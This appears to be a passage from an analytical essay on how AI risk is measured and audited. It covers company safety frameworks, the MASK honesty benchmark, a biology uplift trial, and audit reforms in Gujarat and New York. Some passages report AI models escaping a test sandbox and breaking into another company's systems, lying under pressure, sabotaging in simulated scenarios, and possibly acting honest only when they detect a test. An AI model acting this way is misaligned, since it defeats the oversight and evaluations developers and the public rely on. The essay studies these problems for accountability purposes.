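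Leapfrog's lowest-score rule was open to challenge because staff at a hospital that reports nothing may still wash their hands. In a transparency index, a zero for an undisclosed item is accurate, since the developer has not been transparent about it. The same zero would become worst-case imputation if somebody read the total as a safety score. The index also rewards developers for disclosing unflattering facts, because they can earn the point whatever the disclosure shows.

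### Have frameworks changed what companies do?

The evidence on the effects of frameworks is indirect, because nobody can compare a leading AI company with an otherwise identical one that never wrote a framework. Some of the best evidence comes from the AI Safety Index, which has a separate domain for the risk assessments that companies have carried out. In that domain, the five companies with frameworks got C+, C+, C+, D+ and D−, and the four without one all got an F.

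The association between frameworks and testing is clear, and the reviewers noted that the leaders tie their testing to their frameworks, but the frameworks may not have caused the testing. The companies with frameworks include the richest developers, whose large safety teams would probably run tests anyway. These companies also publish more about their tests, and a company that tested in private would look the same as one that did no testing.

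The index covers both each company's record on whistleblowing and the quality of its policy, which allows a closer comparison of documents with conduct. At several companies, the policy and the record did not match. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable, but found that the company had enforced an agreement barring a person from criticising it and had suppressed dissent in other cases.

Gallagher describes breaches, or apparent breaches, of the frameworks. xAI said in its August 2025 framework that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Google had committed to running new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released an update that more than doubled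 an earlier model's score on a reasoning test, and at first cited the earlier model's evaluations. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said it had run additional evaluations, which confirmed the update was safe, so the complaint may concern publication more than testing.

Frameworks may also affect how companies judge their own results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that it created great pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. That pressure suggests that the policy influenced decisions.

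### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework. The group read the framework as requiring models with this classification to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. Later in the report, according to Gallagher, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

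OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher's account of OpenAI's defence comes from the side that made the accusation, so it may omit some of the company's reasoning.

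Even on OpenAI's reading, under which the safeguards apply only if a model is high on both cyber capability and autonomy, the outcome depends on how the company treats a missing result. OpenAI had a result for cyber capability but no robust result for autonomy. If a company treats the missing result as low, it can release the model without the safeguards and has little reason to develop a better test. Treating it as high until a test shows otherwise would trigger the safeguards and give the company a reason to develop a good test. Unless OpenAI had convincing indirect evidence that the model's autonomy was limited, it interpreted the missing result in its own favour.

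No outside body could settle the question before release. California's attorney general could sue afterwards under SB 53, but would have to persuade a court to accept the Midas Project's reading of the framework. Meanwhile, OpenAI could rewrite the ambiguous passage to match its own reading, as long as it published a justification.

### What publication makes visible

A benefit of safety frameworks is that outsiders can check a company's actions against its published commitments. Critics of GPT-5.3-Codex had a case to argue because OpenAI had published a condition and a consequence. xAI's limit on lying and Google's promise of new evaluations also gave critics a basis for argument. Before 2023, a company could have released the same models with the same precautions, and outsiders would have had no commitment to compare them with.

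It also makes the number of known breaches a poor guide to which companies are careless. Mistral has no published framework to breach, and a promise only to take appropriate measures is so vague that a company can hardly breach it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic damage. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI announced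 the break-in anyway, after Hugging Face had detected and disclosed it.

In November California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, brought under older, more general laws than SB 53. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants it to give up any profits from the practices in question. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If Bonta wins on the deception claim, a company could owe far more for its public assurances than the $1 million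 that SB 53 allows for breaking its framework.

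## Thresholds, benchmarks and trials as measures of AI risk

The easiest way for an AI company to get a number for its safety framework is to use a test that somebody else has built. xAI did this in August 2025 for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. Working out how much risk to accept takes more effort, and running an experiment on human volunteers takes even more.

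### A dishonesty test as a limit on loss of control

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) contains one number on loss of control. Before it releases a model, the company requires "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues designed it to measure honesty separately from accuracy (*The MASK Benchmark*, 2025). A model that repeats a false belief is inaccurate, but it lies only if it contradicts its own belief. The researchers therefore question each model about the same fact twice, once under pressure to say something false and once neutrally.

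*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, gives an example of a test for lying. The model is instructed to act as a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Testers then remove the role and ask the model the same question several times. If it consistently answers no, but told the tourist yes, the answer to the tourist counts as a lie. Evasive answers under pressure don't count, nor do answers where the model has no consistent belief.

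MASK is a decent measure of lying under pressure. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated scoring 86% of the time. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched the scoring in 84% of cases. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest, so a company can't improve its score just by building a bigger model.

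It is much harder to get from there to loss of control. xAI reasons that the exact scenarios are speculative and hard to specify, so it measures tendencies, such as deception, that might make them more likely. That is sensible up to a point, because people who supervise an AI system rely partly on what it tells them. But MASK mostly shows whether a model will say something false when its instructions favour doing so. The AI Lab Watch post argues that this has little to do with whether a model pursues goals of its own. A model that secretly did so would have good reason to answer honestly in a test, so that its developer would release it. xAI warns in its framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

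A model that often lies on MASK is probably unreliable in at least some situations. A result with no lies is less informative, because the model may be trustworthy or may have inferred the test's purpose.

The limit of one half was also easy to meet. Of ten leading models whose rates Ren and colleagues list, eight were already below it in early 2025. Grok 2, one of the two above it, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in 14%. In the rest, it was evasive or its beliefs were unclear. Because evasions don't count as lies, a model could meet xAI's criterion by lying 49% of the time and evading the rest of the time.

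The framework's other number is more clearly linked to the risk it covers. xAI's models must answer fewer than one in 20 of an internal set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. But outsiders cannot run that test, and the AI Lab Watch post points out that xAI did not specify whether the limit applies when users try to trick the model into answering.

### What became of the criterion

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
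|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which covers the coding model that broke the limit, doesn't mention the criterion. Besides arguing that the model was meant for coding, xAI points out that it was less capable than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking. That is a fair point, since a weaker model can do less damage. The argument about coding is odd, because a coding agent runs commands on people's computers, which is one of the more obvious ways to lose control of a model. In any case, the criterion had no exception for weak models or for coding models.

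According to Microsoft's model catalogue entry *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, Grok 4 Fast lied 47% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 63% of the time when it didn't. These figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the criterion did not specify which one counted. xAI rates the model's overall risk as low in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025).

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote that December to comply with Californian law, keeps the criterion word for word. In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK. xAI thinks the improvement may come from the model following instructions better. If so, the test partly measures obedience, which is a problem because obedience can also make a model more dangerous. The same card links better instruction-following to a rise in how often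 the model went along with developer instructions that encouraged misuse, from 16% for Grok 4 to 32%.

xAI published no MASK result for the version of Grok 4.20 in which several agents work together, because the test's instructions interfere with the agents' own. The criterion did not cover missing results, so this blank had no consequence.

The April card also describes a test much closer to loss of control. In simulated scenarios designed to tempt the model into sabotage, Grok 4.20 acted against xAI's interests 4% of the time, compared with 12% for Grok 4. This test is also flawed, because the model mentioned in 9% of the audits that it might be in a test, and may have suspected it in others without saying so. But the test measures the behaviour that worries people, and xAI could have set a limit on how often it occurred.

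In June the company dropped the criterion. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) promises to estimate the probability and severity of each kind of harm, which is closer to what risk specialists recommend. However, it sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Outsiders could see that 71.9% was more than half, but they cannot check an overall judgement, so they have lost a way to catch xAI breaking a promise, though they learned little about loss of control from the old one.

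By August xAI was trading as SpaceXAI and had changed how it scored the test. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) says that MASK-Rectified no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a reasonable way to handle the woolly mammoth problem, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. The fall from 27% to about 1% could come mostly from better behaviour or mostly from the new scoring. SpaceXAI could settle this by scoring one model both ways, much as S&P Global publishes its company ratings with and without modelled estimates.

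### Limits stated as a probability of harm

xAI's criterion was a number, but nobody had worked out what chance of disaster went with a dishonesty rate of 50%. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index want companies to make that connection. They advise Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and they ask OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds too.

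Stelling and colleagues describe how this could work, using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses one indicator of danger and another of how well its safeguards work, and sets a level for each. If the danger indicator reaches its level, the safeguard indicator must reach its own, or the company pauses. The company should use a model of how the harm could happen to explain why this keeps the risk within its tolerance.

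To take an invented example, a company might accept a one in 100,000 chance per year that its model helps someone carry out an attack that kills more than 100 people. It might measure the danger by how much the model improves beginners' success at laboratory work, and its safeguards by the share of dangerous requests that its filters block. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

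Stelling and colleagues give two arguments for stating a number. First, a company that doesn't state a tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot examine it. Second, a stated number makes later weakening visible, whether or not the number is accurate. Readers could see that xAI had dropped its limit on dishonesty, for example, even though the limit was a poor one.

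The main argument for caution is that nobody can estimate these risks well. In their 2024 paper *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that thresholds for risk are better in principle than thresholds for a model's capabilities, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

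The comparison with aviation supports their caution, because aviation engineers can check an estimate against a long record of flights and accidents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that older industries learned gradually from accidents, and that some AI disasters could be too large or too permanent to learn from. They conclude that AI companies need to plan further ahead. That may be right, but the companies would still lack the accident data to check their estimates.

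### When a rough number helps

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a disaster that would cost $10 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of the disaster without it is above 0.1%. If experts' estimates of that chance run from 1% to 10%, they disagree by a factor of ten, but a rough number is good enough here because every estimate is above 0.1%.

Now suppose that pessimists put the chance at 1% and optimists at 0.01%. The safeguard is worth buying if there is more than about a 9% chance that the pessimists are right. The calculation is still some help, because it shows that a company doesn't have to believe the pessimists to act on their warning.

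But a company that would rather not pay could give the pessimists a 5% chance of being right and report a risk of 0.06%, which is below the limit. That precise-looking figure depends almost entirely on the 5%, which nobody can prove wrong. If the company published both estimates and the weight it gave to each, instead of a single figure, readers could at least see that its choice of weights had put the reported risk below the limit.

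A number is also more useful if somebody chose the limit before seeing the result. A company that estimates the risk first can set its tolerance just above the estimate, so that the model passes whatever it can do.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds since 2023. When the company announced version 3.0 in February 2026, it explained that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Capability thresholds therefore share some of the difficulty that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung saw in risk estimates.

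Biology is Anthropic's main example. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

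In such cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as it did for its newer models in May 2025. In effect, it assumed the worst about its own models, whereas OpenAI did the opposite with the missing result on autonomy for GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous requests. If so, a vague threshold improved a decision because the company chose the more expensive option when in doubt.

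That promise became harder to make for the higher levels, because one company might be unable to provide the necessary safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". It also blames a political climate hostile to regulation. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, which would have been compliance theatre, but decided that doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy.

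The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a list of nonbinding public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. It also requires Anthropic to produce a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

The measurement problem explains only part of the change. It explains why Anthropic's thresholds failed to convince governments and other companies, since "we aren't sure" is a weak argument for new laws. But a company can pause when it is unsure, so cost and competition better explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from the day of the release, points out that the policy had always let Anthropic revise key commitments if its competitors did not adopt similar ones.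 The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want the company to reverse the change.

### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic doesn't name the trial it supported, but its description fits one that appeared six days earlier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's index includes such trials among its indicators, so AI companies also have a reason to run them to earn a better grade.

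The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 76 access to the internet without AI models and 77 access to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

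The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

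Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (80% against 62.5%) and significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

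The researchers learned more from counting the intermediate steps than from counting only who finished. Participants spent a total of more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the main outcome summarised that work as nine successes.

A company that relied on benchmark scores alone would probably have overestimated how much its models helped the beginners in this trial. The leading models already outscored experts on written questions about laboratory problems, but beginners often couldn't turn that knowledge into results. In the DNA task, the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

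The trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Participants were beginners, and the results may not apply to people with scientific training or people skilled at using AI. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

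The models in the trial are also old. Most of the work used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in its last weeks. By August 2026, SpaceXAI was comparing its newest model with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The trial can't show how much these later systems would help a beginner.

### Results that a sponsor would not want

MASK produced unwelcome results for xAI quickly and cheaply. Anyone with access to a model can run the public questions, so a company would struggle to hide a bad score for long. But the result was easy to dismiss because the test was only weakly linked to the risk. If xAI had chosen a measure that clearly tracked loss of control, it could hardly have released a model that failed and argued that the failure didn't matter.

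Stating a risk tolerance could embarrass a company before it tests anything. Few companies would want to announce that they accept a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to mass deaths, even if their current practice implies a higher risk. This may be one reason why companies score so badly on defining a tolerance, besides the difficulty of estimating the risk. Even after a company publishes a tolerance, though, it still makes its own risk estimate, and can usually find reasonable assumptions that keep the estimate below the limit.

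The trial could have produced the most damaging result, because a large increase in beginners' success would be hard to dismiss. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. This is a possible weakness, but funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered the main outcome in advance. They lowered the pass mark for producing a virus after the trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI. If the models had helped as much as the researchers expected, the trial would have had about a 90% chance of detecting the effect.

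A bad result would also have stayed relevant for longer than a reassuring one. If models from mid-2025 had made beginners much more successful, newer models would probably help at least as much unless their safeguards prevented it. Because the trial found no clear effect, companies and governments need new trials to learn whether the same is true of newer models, and each trial takes months.

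## Audits and who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A hospital can describe its own hand hygiene generously, and an AI company can choose assumptions that keep its estimated risk below its own limit. Somebody else can check their claims, but how much that adds depends on what the auditor looks at and whether she can report bad news without being penalised.

### What an audit can verify

An auditor can confirm that a document exists, that people followed a procedure, or that an outcome is as claimed.

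| Claim | Document | Procedure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff clean their hands | The hospital has a hygiene policy | Staff fill in the handwashing log | Sensors show that staff wash when they should |
| A factory keeps within pollution limits | The factory filed a report | Somebody took the samples | A second sample gives a similar reading |
| Hiring software is unbiased | The employer posted an audit | The auditor applied the required formula | Equally good applicants do equally well |
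| An AI model is safe to release | The company has a safety framework | The company ran the tests it promised | The model behaves in use as it did in the tests |

An auditor can check a document in an hour. Checking an outcome may take instruments, specialist knowledge and months of work, and the answer may still be unclear. An auditor also runs a greater risk of being proved wrong by certifying that a hospital is safe than by certifying that a policy existed in March. If the client gets the same certificate either way, both auditor and client have reasons to prefer the cheaper document check. A scorer who gives extra credit for anything "audited" encourages this choice, because a certificate for a document then makes weak evidence look strong.

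Michael Power, who studies accounting at the London School of Economics, set out a theory of this drift in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that governments had begun to demand audits of universities, hospitals and many other organisations, as well as of company accounts. Auditors could rarely judge teaching or medical care directly, so they checked whether an organisation had a system for monitoring its own quality. Organisations responded by producing the records such a system needs. The audit was a ritual in the sense that it reassured outsiders whether or not the teaching had improved.

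The idea spread widely. Maltby disputes it in *There is no such thing as audit society*, but acknowledges that it has been extraordinarily successful for an idea from an academic paper about audit. One criticism is that the thesis doesn't explain how the effects of auditing persist and change inside organisations. Power (2024) responds in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* with a model in which producing the audit trail shapes the organisation itself. For instance, a nurse who signs a log after every wash may come to think of the signature as part of good hygiene.

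That makes the theory more complete, but it does not show how often audits are rituals or what would make them informative. An experiment on Indian factories gives much better evidence on the second question.

### Factories that hire their own auditors

Since 1996, certain heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Under the rules, an audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board can decertify a firm that files false reports.

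In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied all 473 plants in one class of this scheme around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. Plants that disclosed their audit fees reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, though a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors had evidently skipped some of the measurements.

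To check the reports, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to take the same readings in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. For particulate matter, the dust and droplets in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, including 73% that were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

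The engineers also found more chimneys with very low emissions than the auditors had reported. Inventing a reading just below the limit saves an auditor the cost of measuring, even when the true reading would have made her client look better. Auditors booked their visits in advance, so some plants may have run their filters just for the visit. That might explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain so many readings just under the limit.

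### What the reform changed

Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

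Near the end of the second year, the engineers checked plants in both groups.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |

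The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the usual system, at most two thirds of the readings that auditors reported as compliant can have been true, even if auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty. Under the reform, that maximum rose to about 92%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more violations at plants in the reformed group, so the improvement did not depend on finding auditors who were more honest.

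Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than in the comparison group. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

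The estimates suggest that the dirtiest plants cleaned up and the rest changed little. This makes sense because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the board's own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when the reading was above ten times the limit.

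### Which part did the work

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show what each one contributed. Pay for accuracy started a year after the rest, however, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the new pay scheme began. Something else could have changed then, but the timing suggests that the bonus helped.

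The bonus was probably not essential, since auditors at the reformed plants already reported higher pollution in the first year. The threat of a second reading may have mattered on its own. Auditors in the comparison group reported more accurately if engineers had recently checked one of their plants. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, because auditors could take the money and keep inventing readings if nobody checked them.

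Each part also seems to depend on the others. If plants can still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency brings in work even when engineers sometimes repeat the readings. If someone else assigns the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the measurements, she still has a reason to skip them.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warn that the result may not apply elsewhere, and that the engineers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. The setting was also favourable because pollution has standard units and an accepted method of measurement, a second team could repeat a reading cheaply within days, and the board was willing to cut off a factory's electricity. The audited number was also close to what people cared about, whereas an honest auditor of a hand hygiene policy can only confirm that the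 policy exists.

The reform did little to reduce the number of plants that submitted no audit. About 30% of plants in each group submitted none in the first year, although the board could close a plant for this. Some said that the requirement didn't apply to them. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that under the usual system the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to submit one.

### A law that let employers decide whether it applied

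New York City's Local Law 144 has this problem on a larger scale. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The employer hires the auditor, as Groves and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work*.

The audit compares how often applicants of each sex and racial group advance. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply while publishing a very low ratio.

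For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and only 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

Nobody could tell from these numbers how many employers had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be hiding a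 bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where outsiders can confirm compliance but cannot establish a breach.

They also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law, so at least some of the blanks were not violations.

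In the disclosure models, audiences penalise silence when they know that almost everyone has a result to show. Here employers had a believable excuse for silence, and disclosure could hurt them because a posted ratio below 0.8 might help a rejected applicant sue under the ordinary discrimination laws. The city's fine for a single violation could reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but if the chance of getting caught were 1%, the expected fine would be $5,475 a year, far less than a discrimination case could cost.

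The posted results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet people in the auditing business told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. Employers whose tools had good ratios may also have been more willing to order an audit, so the pattern is only suggestive.

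### Blanks inside the audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all of that software falls under the law. The city kept no central collection of audits, and some employers overwrote the previous year's report by posting the new one at the same web address.

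Many of the audits had incomplete data because applicants often don't state their sex or race. Suppose that in the earlier example another 20 people applied without stating their sex, and none of them advanced. If all 20 were women, the women's success rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were men, the ratio would rise to 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often be hiding ratios below 0.8.

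The rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, since small samples give unreliable ratios. Employers in the study by Wright and colleagues omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. The omissions are statistically defensible, but applicants from the omitted groups learn nothing about how the software treats their group.

Most employers lease their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's training data and code. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can satisfy the law with an audit that answers few of the questions a job applicant would have.

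### What the city checked

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called the enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the test complaints that the comptroller's staff phoned in to its helpline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so they would gain from stricter enforcement.

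The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the quality of the data. All 32 companies were on the list because outside researchers had found their published audits, so companies that had posted nothing escaped scrutiny. An employer that noticed this would have had one more reason not to post an audit.

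The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But so few complaints could reach it that it would probably have seen little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to review the audits that employers post more closely. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The changes it promised would therefore improve checks on employers that post audits but do much less about employers that post none.

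This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a much more aggressive department under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The department has warned companies about using algorithms in ways that harm workers. Its largest recent settlement, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, was over pay rather than hiring software.

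Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), employers there will have to tell applicants about a tool and the data it uses, but won't need a bias audit. Courts and officials can consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they assess a discrimination claim. This could give employers a reason to test, whereas New York's law mostly gave them a reason to hide the results, though employers in Connecticut can still choose which tests to mention.

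A simpler fix would be for New York to require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool covered by the law. Filing neither would then break the law, and an employer that wanted to hide a tool would have to lie in writing, though it would still have some room to argue about which tools the law covers.

### Auditing an AI company

No American state yet requires AI companies to have their safety frameworks audited, though Illinois will from 2028. California's SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose how they involve outsiders, so a company could apparently comply by truthfully reporting that outsiders took very little part. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review only in some circumstances, and xAI has dropped its promise to let outsiders test its safeguards.

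For now, American developers can mostly decide whether to invite an auditor and what to show them. Auditors have played little visible part in the public disputes over safety frameworks. The complaints about xAI's coding model, Google's February update and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex all came from outsiders who compared what the companies published with what they had promised.

An auditor would have added little in the xAI case, because the company itself published the dishonesty rate that exceeded its limit. In Google's case, she could have checked when the company ran its additional evaluations and whether they covered what the framework required. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the meaning of a sentence. An auditor could have settled it only if she had the authority to interpret the framework and OpenAI had accepted her reading before the release.

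An auditor can verify only as much as her access allows. Anybody who can use a model can ask it the public questions from a benchmark and compare its score with the one the company reported. To check xAI's limit on restricted biology questions, an auditor would also need the questions, the marking scheme and the version of the model that the company tested. To find out whether the company had run a noisy test several times and reported the best result, she would also need a complete log of its tests, including the unpublished ones.

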